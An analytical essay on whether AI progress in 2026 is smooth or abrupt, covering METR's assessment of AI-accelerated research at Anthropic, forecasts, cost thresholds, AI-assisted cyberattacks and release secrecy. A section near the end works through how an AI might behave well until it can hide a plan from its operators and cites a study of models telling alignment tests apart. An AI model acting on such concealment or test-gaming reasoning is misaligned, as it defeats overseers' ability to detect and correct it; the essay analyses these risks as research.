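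The case for a discontinuity is that one new approach roughly doubled the pace of progress, and earlier trends gave no sign of it. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's results far exceeded expectations when OpenAI first showed them in December 2024, though its eventual release was underwhelming by comparison. Larger budgets don't seem to explain the faster progress, because computing costs did not grow any faster, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent acceleration to progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. This weakens the argument that people can foresee large gains by watching how much developers spend.

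Simple extrapolations partly support both sides. In June 2024 the ECI record was 130. At the old pace of 8.3 points a year, it would have reached about 146 two years later, but the actual record was 162.5, a difference of about two years of progress at the old pace. By June 2025 five reasoning models had set records, and a straight line through their current scores predicts 162.6 for June 2026. Such accuracy from five data points is partly luck, but forecasters had a new trend to extrapolate within nine months of the break.

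## Is AI's help with AI research now breaking the trend?

The 2024 speed-up followed a new way of training models. Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, possibly in part because AI now does much of the company's research work. If so, each improvement in the models could help speed up the next.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic wrote in a private version that a factor above 2 was plausible. In early November,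 the company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, hiring, AI use, training computation and test results for released and unreleased models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

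METR bases its public case on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that the AECI uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's own benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on the method, and other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR settled on a rate of about two for well-specified tasks and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

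METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, where researchers told METR they saw only "signs of life."

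Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore argue about the AECI but cannot check the 80 percent, which matters more for whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to combine it.

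### What a doubling implies

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works this out in three steps.

The first concerns algorithms. Effective compute grows through more training computation and better algorithms, and only algorithmic progress has sped up. If each used to supply half of the growth, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

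Better algorithms in turn require both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays on its previous trend, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much effective labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is therefore about 10 times as much effective labor, while Anthropic's employees informally report about 12 times. Cotra compares this to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth far more than having ten times as many colleagues.

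The match between 10 and 12 is less reassuring than it seems. The first number depends heavily on the square root. If labor had an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate would take about 39 times as much labor. The second number is a guess by people who enjoy using the tools, so it may be biased.

Kwa (2026) instead used data from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

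The argument that AI is the main cause also has a gap. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation that goes into training, but experiments use computing power too. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Counting the added computing power for experiments brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. Tadepalli uses a formula in which labor has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power for experiments has an exponent of 0.45. Tripling algorithmic progress through labor alone would then take 7.4 times as much labor. If the computing power for experiments had also tripled relative to its old path, three times as much labor would be enough.

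AI would still be indirectly responsible for some of that, since it made the extra chips worth using. But if each round of the feedback loop needs more chips, the loop can only go as fast as the company can get them.

### The forecast for 2027

METR's report greatly changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In August 2026, the forecaster in the group who expected the fastest progress gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They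 also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They started from METR's two main numbers. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in the group's most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4 percent chance. They then estimated the date in several ways.

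| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

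The first method is the most interesting for this debate because it needs no further acceleration, only progress at the current pace. The agreement among the methods is weak confirmation, though, since several use Anthropic's figures and METR's report was the biggest influence on the forecasters. If the report is wrong about the pace or its cause, several of the dates would shift together.

The report strongly persuaded Davidson that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately persuaded him that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. A doubling of the pace from extra labor contradicts economists who thought a shortage of computing power would prevent one, but the same shortage could still slow research later. Some of the best algorithms may also show their value only in larger models, in which case software research would slow down unless training runs kept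 getting bigger.

### Late reinforcement learning or a larger model

The simplest alternative to the feedback explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have begun a year later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at their ECI records separately and finds that each company's pace has doubled only once. OpenAI's roughly doubled in 2024, which accounts for most of that year's break in the trend and put OpenAI at the frontier for a while. Anthropic's didn't change then, but it doubled in late 2025, and its scores have followed a roughly straight line since.

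This account explains why the industry as a whole isn't moving at four times its old pace. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI's help were important at the beginning, in late 2025. At least one Anthropic researcher whom METR quotes also favors an explanation other than AI's help, but that explanation is redacted. The account is weakest on timing, because Anthropic had a competitive reasoning model by February 2025 and so would have had the method long before using it at scale. It also requires METR to have misjudged what is driving progress now, even though METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not.

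Another possible explanation is model size. Claude Mythos Preview is the first of a family of models above Anthropic's Opus line. By Anthropic's fit, it scored 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier models, whose scores had been rising 13.6 points a year. That is a jump in level equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above the old trend line. If the jump came mostly from building a bigger model, it is weak evidence about how fast research is going.

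Mowshowitz accepts that with public models alone, one could argue for a jump at Mythos and no other change. Unreleased models rule that out, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. But there could have been both a jump and a smaller increase in slope than METR estimated. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with both and found that a slope 1.63 times as steep as before Mythos fit well. On this reading, progress did accelerate, but METR's figure of 1.9 overstates the change because it counts the one-time jump as part of the trend.

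### Evidence from other companies

If AI's help has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should be doing something similar at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, yet the number of experiments per researcher has nearly leveled off. They could be running better experiments instead of more, but the number each researcher runs has grown far less than their token use.

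OpenAI's data on pretraining loss (the prediction error of a model before reinforcement learning) seem to point the other way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Late reinforcement learning can't explain the change, because pretraining loss does not depend on it (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

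But OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Two years of delayed but ordinary human research, combined with a backlog of unused computing power, could produce the same bend in the curve. AI Impacts' method would subtract those two years before counting any jump.

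Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse may be happening now, as *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the ECI shows no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

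Naam doubts that any of these measures is a good guide to real research. Extrapolating from ECI scores gives a frontier time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap arises partly because the extrapolation uses the best model from any company, but it remains large when the same models are compared. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did between June and October.

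This objection is strong against forecasts that treat benchmark horizons as descriptions of real work, but weaker against METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks and compares Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace. An AI that reliably finishes only 12-minute tasks can still speed up a researcher who gives it hundreds of them. Naam has almost no data from Anthropic, and considers it irresponsible of the company to announce that AI may soon double its pace while withholding the evidence.

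### A straight line or a rising slope

Results from the next year should distinguish between some of these explanations. If Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time benefit from a better method, its scores should keep rising along a straight line, steeper than before. If AI's help is compounding, the slope should keep increasing, because each better model would make the following ones arrive sooner.

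The invented figures below show points gained since October 2025 by a company that used to gain 14 a year. In the last column, the gain grows by a third every six months.

| Months since October 2025 | Old pace | Jump of 6 points and a smaller slope change | One slope change | Rising slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| 12 | 14 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 18 | 21 | 39 | 42 | 49 |
| 24 | 28 | 50 | 56 | 78 |

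After a year, the three accelerated versions are tied, and METR had roughly that much evidence when it finished its work. By April 2027 the rising slope is 7 points ahead of the straight line, which is enough to notice if the scores are about as regular as those of reasoning models have been. The two middle columns differ by only 3 points then, so they will be hard to tell apart for longer. Epoch AI's method of fitting rival curves to past models and testing them on later ones would work well for this comparison.

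dprkay already suspects a rising slope, with a pace of about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and about twice the old one now. Several straight lines, each steeper than the last, amount to acceleration. But the AECI may be biased toward straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train toward the benchmarks. METR also warns that Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score near the top. A straight line could therefore hide some compounding. A rising slope would need checking too, since growing budgets for experiments could produce one without much help from AI.

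If progress settled onto a new straight line, this episode would look like 2024 again. People who expect continuity could say that AI's help was one more large but limited improvement, and that the new trend soon became as predictable as the old. Opponents could answer that twice in two years, earlier trends had not predicted a doubling. Either way, there would have been no large jump in level. At 14 points a year, AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is 140 points, and Mythos Preview was about 6 points above the line.

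A rising slope would be much more alarming, and would suggest that AI research has crossed the threshold at which its feedback sustains itself. It would be evidence for a fast takeoff, but not necessarily a discontinuous one. Christiano expects doubling times to keep shrinking, with each model only somewhat better than the last. Forecasters could still predict such progress by fitting a curve, though a straight line would fall further behind each month. A model would have to land far above that curve to support the discontinuity view.

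## Can smooth growth in capability have abrupt effects in the world?

Even if every new model performed exactly as forecasters predicted, its effects could still come as a shock. Suppose a boat's range grows by 10 miles a year and the nearest island is 95 miles away. When the range is 90 miles, sailors can't reach the island, but a year later they can. AI Impacts calls this a payoff threshold, where a technical measure improves steadily but something people care about more, such as economic value or the ability to take over the world, changes all at once.

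How many new islands the boat reaches each year depends on where the islands are as well as on the boat. If ten islands lie at 55, 65, 75 miles and so on, the boat reaches one more each year, but if all ten are 95 miles away, it reaches them all in the same year.

### Paying for the threshold early

AI Impacts argues that value should usually rise more smoothly than technical performance, because people work harder to reach a threshold that is worth a lot. For example, a gun might become a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 meters per second, while extra speed otherwise matters little. If today's guns fire bullets at 100 meters per second, a manufacturer could profit from a 500-meter-per-second gun even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. We should therefore expect someone to build it while it is still very expensive. Bullet speed would jump, but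 buyers would gain little at first, because they would pay almost a hundred times more for a gun that is a hundred times as useful.

The group admits that the argument is theoretical and has little evidence. Its one example is nuclear weapons, which improved explosive power per pound far more clearly than they improved cost-effectiveness.

The new gun's high cost also has to last. If it fell 13-fold a year, the gun would be as cheap as an ordinary one within 22 months, and buyers would then have the hundredfold gain. A gun's price also reflects what it is worth to its maker and buyer, while the person it is pointed at is in the same danger whatever it cost.

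### Overtaking people

One version of the threshold argument applies specifically to AI. People do nearly all the world's intellectual work, so going from slightly worse than people to slightly better could greatly increase AI's value, even if nothing in nature makes that level special. AI Impacts replies that people vary widely in skill, so AI overtakes them at different times. Even compared with a single worker, AI will be better at some tasks and worse at others, so a sharp threshold would appear only if an employer had to choose either the worker or the AI for the whole job. The group would reconsider if people turned out to be very similar in some ability that matters almost everywhere.

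The same reasoning applies to cost. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. A $50,000 car whose price fell that fast would cost $296 after two years. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

Suppose AI can already do two groups of tasks well enough, but using it costs $1,000 per task at first. In the varied group, hiring a person costs from $1 to $1,000 per task, with equal numbers of tasks in each tenfold range. In the similar group, hiring a person costs only $25 to $50 per task.

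| Months | AI's price per task | Varied tasks that AI does more cheaply | Similar tasks that AI does more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | $77 | 37% | 0% |
| 15 | $41 | 46% | 30% |
| 18 | $21 | 56% | 100% |
| 24 | $5.90 | 74% | 100% |
| 33 | $0.86 | 100% | 100% |

AI undercuts people over about 2.7 years on the tasks where human costs vary widely. On the tasks where human costs are similar, it undercuts no one for the first 14 months, then undercuts people on all of them in a little over three months. The price of AI falls at the same rate throughout, so how abrupt the effect is depends on how much human costs vary.

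The price of a particular skill may fall much faster or slower than the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.23 a year on a harder one. At the slower rate, AI would take about seven months to undercut the similar tasks and almost six years to undercut the varied ones.

People may also have to check the AI's work. If checking costs $20 a task, the AI's own price has to fall from $30 to $5 to undercut people on all of the similar tasks, which takes more than eight months instead of three. AI would never undercut people on the 43 percent of varied tasks that people can do for less than $20. AI Impacts is therefore probably right that the economy has no single human threshold, but an occupation in which most tasks cost about the same could change within a few months.

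### The cyberattacks of 2026

Computer security may be a real example. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected public records of discoveries to see whether AI had changed the pace of discovery. They found the clearest acceleration in the discovery of vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into software.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in all of 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown |
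|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 (June 24) |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 (August 5) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) |

Some of this rise may come from a threshold in the expertise a person needs to find flaws. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. Once a model needs that little help, many more people can look for flaws. But companies also spent heavily on the search, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model for finding and fixing flaws.

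Attacks did not rise by as much. The security company VulnCheck counted 45 percent more newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers were known to have used. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts still had not seen a matching rise as of November 3.

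Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools a typical attacker could already get, but that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

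As an example of a payoff threshold, suppose an attempted break-in earns an attacker $20 on average, counting failures. Automated attacks lose money if each attempt costs $25, but at $15 they are profitable against every target of that kind. If costs fall 13-fold a year, they drop from $25 to $15 in about ten weeks. The attacker also doesn't pay for the victim's losses, so the gun argument is no reason to expect the harm to grow smoothly.

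Another good explanation for the sudden rise is the spread of one popular hacking framework, which could have caused it even if no important cost threshold lay nearby. Hacking frameworks are programs that let an AI carry out an attack step by step, and security testers had built such frameworks to probe their clients' defenses. The NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC's "marked rise" is also hard to compare with the fall in costs because it is not a number.

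The general direction was foreseeable, and the NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The timing was much harder to predict, and the agency announced the rise about two months after it began.

Stronger models may soon cross a different threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks on their own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

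Tests of separate skills show less dramatic gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model succeeded at 100 percent of simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for the older model, and at 100 percent of tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent. The success rate for evading detection hardly changed, rising from 51 to 52 percent. But moderate gains in separate skills can greatly improve the odds of completing a whole attack. A model that succeeds at each exploit 85 percent of the time would complete ten in a row only about 20 percent of the time.

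These results can't explain the autumn attacks, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and the attackers the NCSC described mostly used cheaper models. GPT-6 Astra also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, so models may not yet have crossed the threshold for breaching a well-defended organization.

### Did mathematics cross a threshold?

AI also solved several famous mathematical problems within a few months. One serious gap invalidates a proof, so a model that gradually makes fewer errors could go from solving no open problems to solving many, much as all-or-nothing scoring makes a skill seem to appear suddenly. If many problems are about equally hard for AI, it should solve them at about the same time.

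In August 2026, the evidence for a break in the trend was suggestive but weak. METR looked at five established lists of open problems and found three results that AI had helped produce in 2026. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The other two were on a list of 100 problems kept by the mathematician Ben Green. Mathematicians had solved 13 problems on Green's list between 2019 and 2025, a little under two a year. Three results followed between December 2025 and mid-August 2026, including one that answered only half a problem and one that METR did not credit to AI. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, three or more would appear in a period that long about 11 percent of the time.

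The pace of solutions has increased more clearly on the list of problems that Paul Erdős posed, and people credit many solutions in 2026 to AI. But the solution dates are unreliable, and the pace had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain. On a list of problems in computational geometry, progress had slowed, and none of the solutions came from AI.

The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis strengthens the case for a change. In August, METR counted six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as unsolved, and the only solution dated from 2002 and 2003, so the November proof was the second in 26 years. The Riemann hypothesis is also on METR's lists of Hilbert's and Smale's problems, so adding up the lists would count the proof three times. The proof shows that AI can now solve exceptionally hard problems, but a single proof is little evidence of how fast mathematicians and AI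 are solving problems in general.

The number of papers is an even worse guide. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. But Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers on the same site and found that they did not seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that theorems in mathematics papers had no fewer errors than in 2022. That analysis is from June, so it missed the Riemann proof and any effects of the models released later in the year.

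METR found no clear acceleration in work that tries to make a method a little faster or better. Better software has steadily added about 50 Elo points a year to the chess program Stockfish since 2013. An AI system cut the record time for training a standard image-recognition network by about 23 percent, but some earlier cuts were as large.

These differences fit the threshold explanation fairly well. A proof or a break-in either works or does not, whereas a chess program can always get slightly stronger. But METR suggests other reasons for the contrast, including how much people spend on each kind of search, how well the work suits language models and how much companies keep secret. The high rate of discovery may not last. Software and mathematics had both accumulated many unsolved problems over the years, and a model that becomes good enough to solve some of them can work through those quickly.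 The rate would then fall until a better model arrived.

### An AI that waits until it can hide

Yudkowsky gave a more dangerous example of a threshold in 2021. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has a strong reason to behave well, because they would probably notice the rest and shut it down. It loses that reason once it is confident that it can hide everything, so its behavior might change completely even though its ability to hide improved smoothly.

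Suppose a plan takes 100 actions and fails if the operators discover any one of them. An AI that can hide each action 95 percent of the time has a 0.6 percent chance of completing the plan unseen. At 99 percent the chance is 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 90 percent. If the AI would lose as much from discovery as it would gain from success, the plan becomes worthwhile at a little over 99.3 percent. Below that level, the AI would not attempt the plan, so the operators would see nothing wrong.

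Yudkowsky also expected the warning signs to be misleading. Before an AI fully understood its situation, a weaker version would understand just enough to avoid actions its operators would punish. He thought the operators would probably take this as evidence that the AI was good. He thought the stage of nearly complete concealment might last only a couple of hours.

His argument requires an AI that wants something its operators would not allow, and that judges its own chances well. Real models vary, and companies run them a huge number of times. If a model overestimated its ability to hide in only one run in 100,000, ten million runs would produce about 100 failed attempts, and operators could learn from them. As with the islands, a wide spread of thresholds makes the change more gradual. Operators would get less warning if all the copies reasoned alike and accurately judged when they would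 succeed.

Some recent evidence is reassuring. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. People found out, so models sometimes cross boundaries before they can hide it well. But the incidents don't show that the models were trying to hide what they did, so they are weak evidence about how an AI would act if it were waiting for a better opportunity.

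A more worrying finding comes from a November 2026 study, summarized in METR's *Notes*, in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 tests of models' alignment with 36 tests of their capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. A model that knows when people are testing its behavior could behave well only during those tests. The study measured whether models can recognize the tests, which this strategy requires, but it doesn't show that any model uses the strategy.

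### What spreads the effects out

Many effects of AI will arrive more slowly than the capability behind them. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining time went to bureaucracy. If testing, approval and manufacturing take 300 days, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour instead of a day shortens the whole process by about 0.3 percent. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of scientific research will advance less than the digital parts by 2030, though it adds that people will have strong incentives to remove the bottlenecks.

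Adoption also takes time, because companies have different budgets, contracts and levels of trust in AI. If AI became cheaper than people at some job within three months, but companies switched at different times over the next ten years, employment in that job would decline gradually, and we couldn't tell from the decline how suddenly AI had become competitive.

Such delays protect some people less than others. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Criminals don't need a regulator's approval and can try a new tool the day it comes out. So the most abrupt effects may be harmful, while many benefits arrive slowly.

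Legal delays can even make the effects of smooth progress abrupt. Suppose regulators keep self-driving cars off the roads for ten years while the technology improves, and then approve them everywhere on the same day. Road safety would improve much more suddenly than if regulators had let each slightly better version onto the roads as it became ready.

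## How much apparent suddenness comes from secrecy and release timing?

Smooth progress in AI can look abrupt because companies choose what to release and when. People outside a company see only the models it releases, not the gradual improvement between them, so the size of each apparent jump depends partly on how much time has passed since the last release.

The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the ECI. Suppose a company's AI improves steadily at that rate, and the company releases its latest version either every three months or once a year. The table shows how many points the AI has gained and how many of those points the public can see.

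| Months elapsed | Gain inside the company | Visible with quarterly releases | Visible with yearly releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 7 | 0 |
| 11 | 12.8 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Quarterly releases produce steps of 3.5 points, and yearly releases produce one step of 14. Neither counts as a level jump under AI Impacts' method, which subtracts the time since the previous record. An analyst who divides the gain by the time elapsed gets the right rate on either schedule. But people who see only the yearly releases see no progress for a year and then have to deal with all 14 points at once.

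Delays between finishing a model and releasing it are harder to correct for, because outsiders seldom know how long they were. A constant delay only shifts the public curve to the right, but a changing delay also changes its slope. Suppose a company progresses at a steady pace while its delay grows from two months to eight over one year, then shrinks back to two over the next. The public sees six months of progress (7 points) in the first year and 18 months (21 points) in the second, so the pace appears to triple.

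The same advance can surprise some people and not others. The developer is surprised only if a model turns out better than the developer's earlier results suggested. Rivals and governments may learn about a model before its release, through tests, their own similar work or staff who change jobs. Most of the public finds out from a product or a headline.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1

Some AI releases surprise the public even though the technology was not secret. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. The model behind it came from a series that had finished training early that year, and programmers had been able to pay to use similar models for months. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added training for conversation and a free web page that anyone could use. Google already had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but had not released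 it widely.

ChatGPT amazed the public with a model that was already a generation behind OpenAI's best. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT launched, but did not release it until March 2023.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day, although the model had not changed in the meantime. Specialists also had earlier warnings. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November and published a strikingly low training cost for the underlying model in December. On the ECI, R1 scored three points below the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

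Specialists did learn from R1 that a Chinese company was closer to the frontier than many people had assumed, but the frontier itself did not jump. *How far behind are open models* compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks and found that the gap was smallest around R1's release.

### AlphaGo inside and outside DeepMind

Even experts lacked recent information about AlphaGo. The program beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce the result until late January 2016. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, expected to beat it easily in their March match. By then, AlphaGo was almost 600 Elo points stronger than it had been in the games outsiders could study, and Lee lost four games to one.

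One commenter on Astral Codex Ten accepted that AlphaGo's strength would probably have formed a continuous curve if someone inside DeepMind had plotted it. But like Yudkowsky, he objected that people can always find some measure by which progress was smooth. Another commenter argued that AlphaGo's main components had been public for years, and that DeepMind's achievement was to combine them. Rivals could have known about every part and still not foreseen the result.

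The first reader's objection is strong if continuity matters because it gives people time to prepare. It is weaker as a claim about how technology develops, because if DeepMind reached its result through many small improvements, a rival with similar resources could probably have followed the same path.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case from 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a new model widely. Internal use began on February 24. METR, Epoch AI and government organizations tested the model before Anthropic announced it on April 7.

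The public still couldn't use Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered it to more than 40 organizations for defensive security work and expected rivals to match it in six to 18 months. Less than five months later, on September 1, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). When Anthropic released the next model of this class, most users got Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Only trusted partners got Mythos 5, which lacks them.

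METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and added the model to its public chart on May 8. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR publishes a time horizon only after a model becomes public, and it warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. The chart therefore shows when outsiders could learn about an ability, which may be months after a company first had it.

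Before METR published its figure, outsiders estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon themselves. *Over eight months of progress in two* started from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, converted Mythos Preview's gain on Anthropic's index into 2.86 doublings, and arrived at 87 hours. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expected about 40 hours. METR's range excludes 87 hours but includes both Todd's estimate and Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so METR's test couldn't show whether there had been a jump.

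The choice of dates also affects estimates of how fast progress is. A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* counted 61 days from the release of Opus 4.6 to the announcement of Mythos Preview, and calculated that the time horizon had doubled every 24 days. But staff had presumably been using Opus 4.6 before its release, just as they used Mythos Preview before its announcement. A fair comparison would use the same milestone for both models, such as the first day of wide internal use, but Anthropic has published that date only for Mythos Preview.

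However, secrecy can't explain the whole jump. Anthropic's own data also showed a modest jump, with Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. The six weeks between internal use and the announcement account for only about 1.6 points of ordinary progress, and dating the model from its internal use would put it even further above the trend.

### Stronger models behind closed doors

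Companies disclosed less about the models that followed.

| Model | Inside the company | First public news | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | In wide use from February 24 | April 7 | Detailed test results |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | In use by July 15 | August 14 | It was somewhat better than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Dates not public | September 28 | It fell short of OpenAI's safety standards |
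| Later research models | Dates not public | October and November | They had produced mathematical proofs |
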